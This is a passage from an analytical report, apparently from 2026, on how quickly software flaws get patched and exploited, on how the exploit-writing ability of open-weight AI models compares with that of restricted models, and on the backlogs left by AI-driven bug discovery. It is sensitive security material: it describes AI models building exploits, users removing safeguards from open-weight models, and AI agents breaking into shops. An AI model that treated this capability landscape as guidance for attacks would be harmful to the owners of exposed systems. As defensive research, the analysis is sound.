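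Unpatched computers get less of this indirect protection than cars that haven't been updated. A car thief who picks an updated car wastes several minutes and risks arrest, so the whole model becomes less attractive to thieves as more cars are updated. Someone attacking servers can use a program to try every address on the internet with almost no effort or expense, and loses nothing when most of the servers turn out to be patched.

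### How a tail ends

Owners patched a 2019 flaw in Citrix's remote-access equipment, nicknamed Shitrix, fairly quickly and almost completely, but Kopriva calls such cases exceptions. More often, the number of systems still vulnerable falls because those systems are taken out of service.

**Replacement** removes the flaw for good, but only as fast as people buy new equipment. Hastings and colleagues tracked individual models of Cisco's small-business routers and found that the number online usually began to fall slowly once Cisco announced the model's end of life. A company can replace its equipment early, but a family is unlikely to scrap a working 2022 Kia because it lacks an immobiliser, and many of these cars will still be on the road in the 2030s. Replacement also fails if the new product has the old flaw. Linux developers fixed the main cause of the shared primes in July 2012, but nearly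 three years later, Huawei devices with the same weakness began to appear online, and their number grew quickly.

**Disconnection** is much faster, as the French supermarkets showed, because the owner doesn't need a patch, a new device or the maker's help. It suits equipment that can do its job without the internet, such as a freezer, but not an online shop's web server. The French figures suggest that owners who could disconnect at any time tend to wait until an attack affects them or others like them.

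**Refusing to accept weak keys** works even on owners who would never act on a warning. If browsers reject a website's certificate, visitors see an error until the owner replaces the key. The rule against 1024-bit keys had a fixed date and applied to every public website, so nobody had to persuade owners one at a time. Mail services can do the same, and RFC 8301 already requires them to treat signatures made with keys shorter than 1024 bits as invalid.

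Insurers have some of this power over physical products. In January 2023, a month before the Hyundai and Kia update came out, CNN reported that State Farm and Progressive had stopped selling new policies for some of the affected cars in certain areas. That put pressure on the manufacturers, but it also penalised owners who had no fix to install yet. Because the update followed so soon, it's impossible to tell from the theft figures how much difference the insurers made.

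A gatekeeper such as a browser can put pressure only on systems that need its approval. Almost none of the weak keys that Hastings and colleagues found were in browser-trusted certificates, because the devices had generated their own certificates. The devices' administrators were already used to clicking past a browser warning to reach the settings page, so a stricter browser rule would have changed little unless it locked them out completely.

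## How fast attackers use a new flaw or a new tool

The harm from slow repairs depends on when attackers arrive, which depends on two delays. The first is the time from the disclosure of a flaw to the first attack on it. The second is the time from when one AI company has a model with a new ability, such as writing exploits on its own, to when anyone can download a model with the same ability. The two delays have followed quite different patterns so far.

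### From disclosure to attack

The most widely quoted figures come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. For each flaw that attackers are known to have used, Mandiant counts the days from the patch to the first attack. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives a mean of 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and 5 days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts the average first attack one day before the patch for 2024 and an estimated seven days before it for 2025.

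Lbath and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST and universities in Grenoble and Maryland found no such acceleration in CISA's KEV catalogue. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record, the median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Public exploit code didn't appear earlier either. It came a median of five days after the record in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

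VulnCheck, which sells data about exploited flaws, keeps a longer list of them than CISA does. In 2024, 23.6% of the flaws it added had evidence of an attack on or before the day they were published. That share rose to 29.0% in 2025 (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026) and fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026).

Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that the median time from publication to CISA's listing fell in 2025. But the yearly medians that Lbath and colleagues found vary by a few days, so one year's fall is weak evidence of a trend.

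### Why the figures disagree

All of these results can be correct. As with repair times, a few slow cases move the mean far more than the median. In an invented example, the first attacks on ten flaws came −90, −20, −3, 0, 2, 5, 20, 60, 200 and 900 days after disclosure.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | 107 days |
| Mean without the slowest flaw | 19 days |
| Mean without the two slowest | −3 days |
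| Median of all ten | 3.5 days |
| Median without the two slowest | 1 day |
| Share attacked by the day of disclosure | 40% |

The attackers behave the same way in every row. Dropping the two slowest flaws lowers the mean by about 110 days and the median by 2.5 days.

Slow cases became rarer in Mandiant's sample. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that in earlier years, attackers took more than six months to start using each of at least a quarter of the flaws. In 2023 they took that long with only two of the 41 N-days. Some of this is probably a real change in behaviour, but the newest flaws also had the least time for slow cases to turn up, as with the Qualys repair times. Mandiant's 2023 analysis was published in October 2024, so it could not include a flaw disclosed in December 2023 and first attacked in 2025.

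Lbath and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking every flaw for the same 90 days, so their median can't show whether attacks that used to begin after a year now begin after four months.

Zero-days also lower Mandiant's mean. They made up 97 of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023, or 70%, compared with 61–62% in earlier years. This larger share explains little of the fall in the mean from 32 days to 5. For it to cause the fall alone, N-day attacks would have had to start, on average, more than 300 days later than zero-day attacks. So the averages within the two groups must have changed too. Attackers may have moved faster, or investigators may have become better at tracing the first attack. CPO Magazine notes that many first-attack dates are estimates, and that some sources give only the month or quarter.

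A negative time to exploit also depends on when the maker releases the patch. If attackers start using a flaw on 1 March and the maker releases the patch on 22 March instead of 15 March, the time to exploit drops from −14 days to −21, even though the attackers did nothing differently.

Operators can't prevent the first attacks on a zero-day by patching faster, because no patch exists yet, and these flaws do a lot of damage. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, found that most of the flaws attackers used most often in 2023 began as zero-days, up from fewer than half in 2022 (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*). A patch still matters after the first attacks because other attackers join in. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint servers before the July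 2025 patches, and Help Net Security reports that three more used it afterwards.

VulnCheck's data contain a similar but smaller puzzle. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, which Garrity takes as a sign that attackers are getting faster. These medians are much longer than the two to five days in CISA's data because VulnCheck counts every flaw with newly found evidence of attacks, however old the flaw. The table is calculated from the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

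| First known attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| 1–2 years later | 10% | 11% |
| 2–4 years later | 13% | 7% |
| More than 4 years later | 13% | 11% |

The share of flaws attacked within a month of publication was 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The median fell mostly because flaws more than two years old made up 19% of the list, down from 26%.

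If attackers are writing exploits from public patches faster, the effect should appear in the second row. Attackers first used 80 flaws between one and 31 days after publication in all of 2025, and 75 in the first six months of 2026. However, the share in the first row fell by almost as much as the share in the second row rose. That could happen if attackers kept the same pace and makers published their records a little sooner, and half a year of data is too little to tell whether attackers got faster.

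### Most flaws are never attacked

Every sample described so far includes only flaws that attackers used, which are a small minority of all flaws. Garrity compares the number of flaws VulnCheck adds to its list of exploited flaws with the number published in the same period. This ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. It was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, when the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% and the number published rose by 45%.

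This ratio only approximates the chance that a new flaw will be attacked, because many flaws on the list are years old. Garrity counts about 200 new flaws from the first half of 2026 that attackers used within 31 days, almost the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). That is roughly 0.6% of the flaws published in those six months. The median of two to five days therefore describes a small group of flaws that attackers wanted to use, and an operator who applied it to every new flaw would be wrong about nearly all of them.

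Predicting which flaws will be in that group is hard. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that among flaws disclosed in 2023 with a public exploit, 72% had no known attacks, nor did 58% of those that made the news. Mandiant's analysts thought the difficulty of an attack and the value of the target mattered more than public exploits or news coverage, and compared two flaws to show this. Attackers quickly used a published exploit for a WordPress payment plug-in because it was simple enough to run automatically against many sites. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software, although it also had public exploits and received immediate attention. Exploiting it required corrupting the program's memory in a precise way and getting past several standard protections.

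The number of public exploits has also become a less reliable measure of danger. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws assigned identifiers in 2025, but much of the growth in exploit coverage came from AI-generated code, some of which was misleading or didn't work.

Flaws found with the help of AI don't seem more attractive to attackers than others. Garrity matched 1,061 of them against VulnCheck's list and found 14 with confirmed attacks, or 1.3%. Many of the 1,061 are recent, so this share will probably rise.

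### The first attack and the rest

Averages based on first attacks don't show how attacks spread afterwards. Pauley and colleagues measured this with an internet telescope, a set of servers used only to record what strangers send them. They ran about 300 servers at a time in Amazon's cloud. Each server accepted connections but sent nothing back, and after around ten minutes they replaced it with a new one at a different address. They compared the recorded traffic with the signatures that network filters use to recognise attacks, and found attacks on 63 newly published flaws between March 2021 and March 2023.

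An older method scores coordinated disclosure only by the order of events, such as whether a defence was available before the first attack. By that method, disclosure succeeded 56% of the time. But Pauley and colleagues found that existing filter rules would have stopped 95% of the attack traffic. A few early attackers can therefore make the disclosure of a flaw look like a failure even if most servers are first attacked after a defence exists.

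The 95% figure is based on the assumption that operators install new filter rules automatically, but many don't filter at all. The telescope also can't detect an attack aimed at a single company. Its servers never reply, so it may miss attackers who check what a server is running before they send the exploit, and these careful attackers are the most likely to have a zero-day.

### How long a capability stays exclusive

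The company behind a restricted AI model can choose its users, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses these controls once anyone can download the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that nobody can recall the copies. The lag between the best restricted model and the first open-weight model to match it therefore roughly measures how long defenders have before most attackers get the same ability.

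| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview, building complete browser-engine exploits | About 4 months |
| GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, short security tasks | 4 months |
| GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, attacks on a simulated company network | Almost 7 months |
| Best scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| First documented use on real software without human help | 10–14 months |

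Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM 5.3 for two weeks. Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it needed the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. Lbath and colleagues report a later test by Anthropic in which GLM 5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. That difference is small enough to be chance.

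The second and third rows show how much the choice of task matters. AISI gave the models 70 short problems, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does from its compiled form. GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from February. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. AISI's longer test was a 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GLM 5.2 got only as far in this test as a model from November 2025. AISI considers this result weaker because it has fewer such networks and they contain no defenders. Still, someone who needs a single exploit may get a good enough open-weight model several months before someone who wants a model to run a whole break-in.

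AISI found an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warned that these figures didn't predict how soon an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's unusually large advance. About a month later, GLM 5.3 matched that advance in building exploits.

Lbath and colleagues got the eight-month estimate by fitting trend lines to 104 record scores by open and closed models, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 10 months. Their range of 10 to 14 months is for finding flaws in real software and proving that they are real. It covers the time from the first system of any kind to do this unaided to the first documented case with an open-weight model. They treat it as an upper limit because someone may have done the same thing earlier without publishing it.

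These lags don't include the time criminals need to put a downloaded model to use. GLM 5.3 builds on a model with 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, so it needs powerful servers. Attackers can rent or steal access to such servers, but they also have to connect the model to their own tools and learn what it does well.

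### Why attacks have not sped up to match

AI models, including GLM 5.3, have written working exploits from public patches, in some cases within hours. If attackers had done the same on a large scale, one would expect them to have attacked many more flaws in the first days after disclosure, but counts from CISA and VulnCheck show no such increase.

The price of running the models is unlikely to be the reason. AISI estimates that a very long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. Lbath and colleagues cite a September 2026 report of AI agents breaking into hundreds of online shops for about $25 each. A new Windows exploit cost about $2,000 in the test by Xiao and colleagues, but a ransomware group could recover that from one victim.

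A better explanation is that writing exploits seldom held attackers back. Among the 2025 break-ins where Mandiant could identify the way in, only 32% began with an exploit, while 11% began with a phone call that tricked an employee and 10% with access that another group had already gained. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins to basic human and systemic failures and does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. After a break-in, criminals still have to move through the network and collect the money. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe agrees that no single task limits most of this criminal economy but concludes, more worryingly, that a private AI agent could transform the business by helping with many of the tasks at once.

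Slow patching gives attackers another reason not to hurry. Going by the Qualys data, a group that waits a month for someone else's reliable exploit still finds about a third of the machines vulnerable. The Five Eyes agencies found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure, so most of them lose little by waiting a few days. Speed matters more to a group that wants a particular victim or wants to break in before rival groups do.

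The records could also be missing a real change. VulnCheck put vulnerable machines online as decoys and saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws it added to its list in the first half of 2026. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. VulnCheck's longer list shows no surge either, so gaps in CISA's catalogue can't fully explain why none appears, but both lists depend on someone noticing an attack and reporting it. Both also record only the first known attack on each flaw. If a flaw was first attacked on its third day and AI allowed a hundred more groups to attack it that day, the recorded time to exploit would still be three days. Few reports identify the attacker's tools. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents, and they conclude that the records can't yet show whether attackers rarely use such agents or use them in ways the catalogues miss.

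The dates of the data make the lack of a surge less reassuring. VulnCheck's figures stop at the end of June 2026, and CISA's catalogue figures cover flaws published up to mid-July. Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.3 in August. Nearly all the evidence on the speed of attacks therefore comes from a period when the best exploit-writing models were still under their developers' control. The figures may have stayed steady because attackers have little use for such models, or because most attackers didn't have them yet.

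## What happened to fixing when AI multiplied the flaws found

Attacks had not visibly sped up by mid-2026, but the people who fix flaws already had far more to handle. The increase came within months, which makes 2026 a natural experiment. If makers and operators can fix only a limited number of flaws at a time, their delays or backlogs should have grown. The experiment has no control group, because the surge reached most of the large makers, and some of them were also using AI to write fixes.

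### More than twice as many flaws

The broadest measurements come from Lbath and colleagues' November 2026 study, which covers 304,028 CVE records published since 2018. They also timed about 1,400 coordinated disclosures from report to patch.

Organisations published 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, 2.3 times as many. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the 2026 total passed 100,000 on 13 November.

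Software makers and open-source projects published 2.8 times as many records of flaws in their own software, whereas since 2019 the number had grown by a factor of at most 1.3 a year. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew by a factor of only 1.6. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI searching so far, because they have always had full access to their code.

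Only 2,290 of the 2026 records, less than 3%, name an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in all of 2025. Most records name no tool at all, so the real share is higher by an unknown amount. More diligent record-keeping could explain some of the rise, but it would not easily explain why people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Outside the Linux kernel, the flaw's age is known for only 2% to 3% of records. In 2026, 70% of the credits went to people or teams that no earlier record had credited.

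The number of flaws Microsoft published each month shows when the surge arrived. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a news site's tally based on Microsoft's data, counts each flaw once, in the month Microsoft first published it, and leaves out flaws in other companies' software.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 165 | 124 |
| February | 66 | 61 |
| March | 65 | 97 |
| April | 132 | 181 |
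| May | 80 | 162 |
| June | 72 | 220 |
| July | 137 | 662 |
| August | 116 | 457 |
| September | 94 | 998 |
| October | 180 | 1,475 |
| November | 71 | 1,115 |
| Total | 1,178 | 5,552 |

The 2026 count was about 1.5 times the previous year's up to June and almost eight times from July onwards. Other counts differ somewhat. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) gives 1,093 flaws for the main November release, while *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) gives 1,235, probably because the larger figure includes flaws in other companies' code.

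Microsoft's explanation changed during the year. In April it said that the month's release did not reflect a significant increase in AI-driven discoveries, according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. In May, in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), it credited a mixture of automation, AI and wider participation by researchers, and said no single model was the cause. By November, Krebs reports, the company was crediting AI with helping to find and fix so many flaws.

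These totals mostly count fixes, because Microsoft normally publishes a flaw when the patch is ready. They show that a large company can increase its output of patches several times over within months, but not how many flaws Microsoft has found and not yet fixed.

### How quickly makers responded

Lbath and colleagues took most of their repair times from the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to makers. ZDI gives makers 120 days to release a fix. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to patch was between 96 and 119 days. In the latest quarter it was 148 days, the highest in the series, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

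The steady yearly median is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample dates each flaw by when its patch was released. A patch released in August 2026 after a typical delay fixed a flaw reported around April, before the surge was steepest. Only the latest quarter consists mainly of flaws that makers were working on throughout the summer. Its high median could be chance or the first sign of a slowdown.

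None of the ZDI reports in the sample credits an AI system, so the figures can show whether AI findings have crowded out other reports, but not how quickly makers handle the AI findings. The median also leaves out flaws that makers hadn't fixed.

According to Chrome's public bug tracker, Google's developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. The median was 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder. These fixes may have been faster because AI systems send clearer evidence or find flaws that are easier to fix. Most of the AI reports are also recent, so their median may not yet include the slowest repairs.

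### Whose flaws get fixed

The share of reports that lead to a fix varies much more than the speed of the fixes. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes by how the finder reaches the owner of the code. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are older systems that feed software unusual inputs until something crashes. Projects build OSS-Fuzz into their own development, while syzbot sends its reports to Linux kernel developers. Big Sleep, FuzzingBrain and XBOW are AI systems that search for flaws. OpenAI runs Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits.

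| How reports arrive | Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the owner's own work | OSS-Fuzz | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Selected reports from outside | Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Selected reports from outside | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| Selected reports from outside | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports from outside | syzbot, 2019–2023 | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
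| Bulk reports from outside | Anthropic, reviewed by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Bulk reports from outside | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| Bulk reports from outside | XBOW, through the HackerOne platform | 1,060 | 12% |
| Bulk reports from outside | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft have shipped many times more fixes since they began scanning their own code with AI. The table leaves them out because they count the fixes they ship but don't count the flaws that remain open. OSS-Fuzz is the closest substitute for them.

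The programmes differ in too many ways to conclude that sending reports in bulk causes them to fail. Project Zero picks a few serious flaws, often in the products of companies with paid security staff, whereas a bulk programme may send dozens of minor ones to a volunteer. Some reports are wrong. HackerOne's customers judged only 72% of XBOW's closed reports genuine. The time allowed for fixes also varies, since some figures cover the first 90 days and others count everything up to a certain date, including reports sent the week before.

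Anthropic's two rows come closest to a fair comparison, because the same company's models found the flaws in both. But the outside firms prioritize critical and high-severity flaws, and the reports sent directly may include false alarms, so the fivefold difference can't be attributed to the review alone. Syzbot's 26% also shows that only a small share of bulk reports was fixed even before AI was used to search for flaws.

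Anthropic's public dashboard shows that flaws in open-source projects were reported faster than they were patched between May and November 2026. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported an average of about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23.

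This backlog exists only partly because the reports are new. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. The patch count is inexact because Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch. It can also overstate the programme's effect, since VulnCheck found cases in which the patch appeared to come out before Anthropic sent its report.

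Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, or 71%, so most of the delay comes after someone has seen the report. By comparison, only 5.8% of website warnings demonstrably reached anyone in the 2016 experiment by Stock and colleagues.

Ready-made patches help less than one might expect. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme of the same name in which security engineers review each finding before it reaches a maintainer. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) stresses that the programme sends patches as well as reports. In one count by Trail of Bits, 1,357 of 2,036 reported flaws were confirmed. Maintainers had accepted 466 fixes and another 213 were still open, so almost a third of the fixes already written were awaiting acceptance.

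More possible flaws are awaiting review before they can be reported to maintainers. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic says this human review is what limits how many flaws it can report. If the reviewers worked faster, the maintainers' backlog would grow faster.

### The operators' workload

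Operators' workload was growing well before 2026. Abbasi reports that the number of instances of flaws in CISA's KEV catalog in the Qualys data rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four reporting years. The number still open 28 days after CISA's listing rose from 31 million to 184 million. In the last of those years, customers fixed 30% more instances before CISA listed the flaw than they had the year before, but the total number of instances grew by 78%, so the share fixed before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

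The median time to close an instance, which leaves out those still open, stayed at nine days.

All of this growth predates the 2026 surge. Comparable data on how operators coped with the surge don't exist yet, but there is reason to expect that their workload grew less than the number of flaws. CISA adds a flaw to its KEV catalogue only after attackers have used it. KBY Technologies counted 41 Microsoft flaws added from January to November 2026, up from 38 in the same months of 2025.

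The number of flaws is also a poor measure of how much work it takes to install the fixes. Windows accounted for 726 of the 1,094 flaws in Microsoft's November release (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*). An administrator installs the Windows fixes as one package, whether it contains 70 fixes or 700. The work grows more for products that need separate updates, such as SharePoint and SQL Server, because someone has to decide which to update first.

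The increase has still created more work for large organisations. Hendrix and Faler mention that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Claude Mythos had found.

### Backlog as a queue

A simple calculation shows why a moderate increase in work can have a large effect:

backlog next week = backlog this week + arrivals − capacity

Delays rise steeply even before a team is overloaded. Suppose a team can fix 100 flaws a week and an average of 95 arrive. The team keeps up, but it can't save spare time from quiet weeks for busy ones, because the backlog can't fall below zero. If flaws arrive at random and each takes a different time to fix, standard queueing theory gives an average time from arrival to fix of 1/(100 − 95) weeks, or 1.4 days. At 99 arrivals a week, it would be seven days.

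If arrivals jump to 210 a week, roughly the same proportional rise as in CVE records, the backlog grows by 110 flaws a week. A team that always fixes the oldest flaw first then takes longer and longer to reach new ones.

| Weeks since the jump | Backlog | Wait for a flaw that arrives now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 440 | 4 weeks |
| 13 | 1,430 | 14 weeks |
| 26 | 2,860 | 29 weeks |
| 52 | 5,720 | 57 weeks |

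Even a short surge in discoveries could leave a backlog that lasts for years, whether or not the supply of flaws eventually runs out. If new flaws fell back to 95 a week after half a year, the team could fix only five old ones a week and would need 11 years to clear all 2,860. To clear them in another half-year, it would have to fix about 205 flaws a week, roughly double its old capacity.

The team's median time to fix could still look excellent. Suppose it fixes 100 of each week's 210 new flaws within days and never returns to the other 110. The median stays at a few days indefinitely, while the share fixed drops to 48%. A steady median, such as Qualys' nine days, could come from a team that is keeping up or from one that has given up on half its work.

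The real data only partly fit this model. Open-source maintainers look overloaded, since Anthropic alone reports more than six flaws for every one they patch. Qualys' customers don't look like a team with a fixed capacity, because the number of instances they had closed by 28 days after CISA's listing rose by about 59% in the last year, although the total number of instances grew by 78%. Software makers can also raise their capacity. Microsoft describes automating the review of flaws found in its own code to handle more of them in less time.

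### A model of overloaded triage

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, extends the queue to a whole organisation and asks how a backlog could help a break-in spread. Each system has U hidden flaws and B known ones waiting for a fix. Without AI, people find hidden flaws at a rate λ, and AI multiplies that rate by k. A proportion θ of the findings needs action, and the team can fix at most μ at a time. The backlog then changes at the rate

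dB/dt = θkλU − min(B, μ)

The backlog keeps growing if k, the factor by which AI multiplies discoveries, is greater than μ/(θλU), the capacity divided by the arrivals without AI. For the team in the earlier example, that limit is 100/95, so about 5% more discoveries would overload it. The overload can end if the stock of hidden flaws shrinks, but programmers keep adding new ones, so arrivals never fall to zero.

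Faghani then assumes that overloaded teams make worse decisions. If L is the number of findings that need action divided by the number the team can assess, the quality of triage (deciding what to fix first) is

Q = 1/(1 + γ(L − 1)) when L is greater than 1

The constant γ sets how badly overload affects people. When γ = 1 and the team has 2.1 times as many findings as it can handle, Q falls to 0.48. The model divides the danger from each flaw by Q, so the same backlog becomes about twice as dangerous.

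The last part of the model is a network. A break-in at system i can spread to system j with a strength of

M = w × (1 − S) × (1 − e^(−ζB))

where w is the strength of the link, S is how well the organisation has separated the two systems, B is the backlog at j, and ζ sets how much a backlog helps the attacker. At Faghani's usual value of ζ = 0.55, one unfixed flaw gives the last factor a value of 0.42 and three give 0.81. Faghani proves that a small break-in dies out if κρ(M) < δ and spreads if it is greater. Here ρ(M) is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these strengths, a measure of how much a break-in multiplies as it moves along the links. The constant κ scales the spread, and δ is the rate at which defenders contain infected systems. The proof treats the backlog as frozen while the break-in spreads.

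In simulations of 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, backlog and damage both grew as k increased. Faghani tested several defences at k = 8 on a network in which a few hubs have most of the links. Doubling the capacity to fix flaws left 66% of the network compromised, weighted by importance. Weakening the links by 60% left 83% compromised, and doing both left 62%. Faghani claims in the paper's summary that separating systems can work better than faster fixing in networks with hubs, but faster fixing worked better in these simulations.

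The percentages aren't forecasts, because Faghani didn't fit the parameters to a real organisation and the damage is sensitive to ζ, which most organisations can't measure. Even with the defences, attackers compromised a fifth of the network within about two and a half steps, so the simulated organisations were badly compromised almost from the start. The proof assumes that defenders clean up compromised systems, but the simulation leaves this out. The model is useful because it shows how overload can do harm by delaying the most important fixes, as well as by delaying fixes in general.

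### Which flaws remain

The number of flaws in a backlog doesn't show how they differ. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that the unfixed ones are a biased sample because teams do the easy fixes first. A fix is hard when it changes the basic structure of a program, involves several components or touches something that other parts depend on. Sistany thinks roughly the same properties make a flaw valuable to attackers. For example, if a designer lets one service trust another when it shouldn't, everything built on that decision inherits the mistake.

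A made-up case shows how much the bias could matter. Of 100 flaws, 80 take one day each to fix and 20 take ten days each. In 80 days, a team can fix all the easy ones and report that it has fixed 80% of its flaws, but 71% of the work remains. Better tools for writing patches could increase the bias, because they work best on simple, well-described flaws.

Sistany also gives a counterexample, a memory error in code that reads files or messages from strangers. Such an error is usually easy to fix, but attackers will still pay a lot for it because they can reach it easily. Flaws that are harder to fix are therefore not always worth more to attackers. Sistany settles for the weaker claim that structural flaws are over-represented among those that remain. Fixing severe flaws first would reduce this bias, as long as teams recognise which ones are severe.

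The argument is plausible but untested. To test it, researchers would need to know what share of known flaws each maker fixes before a release, and which kinds it leaves unfixed. No maker publishes this. Sistany instead uses Verizon's figures for operators, who install patches but don't have to write them. Publishing the share could also discourage makers from looking for flaws, since finding fewer could raise it.

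A list of unfixed flaws is itself valuable to a thief, because someone has already confirmed each flaw and rated its severity. Such a list was easy to overlook when backlogs were small, but a company that scans its code with AI may now keep thousands of entries in an ordinary issue tracker.

US government policy already lets agencies delay fixing some flaws. In June 2026, according to Sistany, CISA replaced its 2021 directive with one that sorts flaws by the system's exposure, known attacks, the ease of automating an attack and the damage it could do. Agencies have three days to fix the most urgent flaws. The least urgent can wait until the system's next major upgrade, which has no fixed date. Sistany agrees that agencies have to prioritise, but points out that a deep structural flaw in a system with no internet connection would be ranked among the least urgent.

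## What makes fixing faster, and what haste breaks

Organisations can shrink a backlog only by installing patches faster or needing fewer of them. The table lists five measures, starting with the one with the best evidence that it shortens the time real systems stay open to attack.

| Measure | What it changes | Evidence that it shortens exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | Installing the patch | Several large studies, none of them randomised |
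| Legal deadlines | Installing the patch | One comparison with organisations that had no deadline |
| Memory-safe languages | Keeping flaws out of new code | Strong evidence of fewer flaws, but no help with existing ones |
| Blocking at the network edge | Protecting a machine until it gets the patch | One study of attack traffic, with an optimistic assumption |
| AI-written patches | Writing the patch | Good acceptance rates, but no measured effect on exposure |

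Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence that each of 15 measures works, and called it strong only for memory-safe languages. They found no test of any measure against an attacker using AI. The five measures here are ordered instead by how much sooner they make existing systems safe, and none has evidence as clean as the randomised trial of warning emails after Heartbleed.

### Automatic updates

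An automatic updater downloads and installs new versions of a program without asking, so nobody has to notice the patch or remember to install it. In the Symantec data, Nappa and colleagues found that half of the vulnerable computers had a patch after a median of 27 days when the program updated itself silently, compared with 41 days when users had to take part. The median fell from 97 days to 62 for Adobe Reader and from 158 to 107 for Flash.

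The real gain may be smaller, because Reader and Flash switched to silent updates in 2012, the last year of the data, so patches that spread slowly had less time to be counted.

Automatic updates can also leave some computers unpatched for more than a year. Chrome has updated itself since its first version, but a patch still took 246 days to reach 90% of the vulnerable computers and 447 days to reach 95%. An earlier study of visits to Google's websites had found 97% of Chrome copies up to date within 21 days. That study could count only browsers in use, whereas the Symantec data behind the longer figures included copies that people had installed and rarely opened. Nappa and colleagues recommend that updaters run in the background and search the disk for every copy of the program.

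Nappa and colleagues review a study of 300 million Windows Update users, in which 80% received a new patch within 24 hours. About 90% had every earlier patch, compared with fewer than 5% before Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default. These figures exclude computers whose administrators had switched the service off, which is common in companies.

Programmers can automate updates too. Most programs contain libraries written by other people, and a tool can propose a change whenever one of those libraries gets a security fix. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which projects accepted 65% of these proposals, and 3% stopped the program from building.

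#### How staged rollout works

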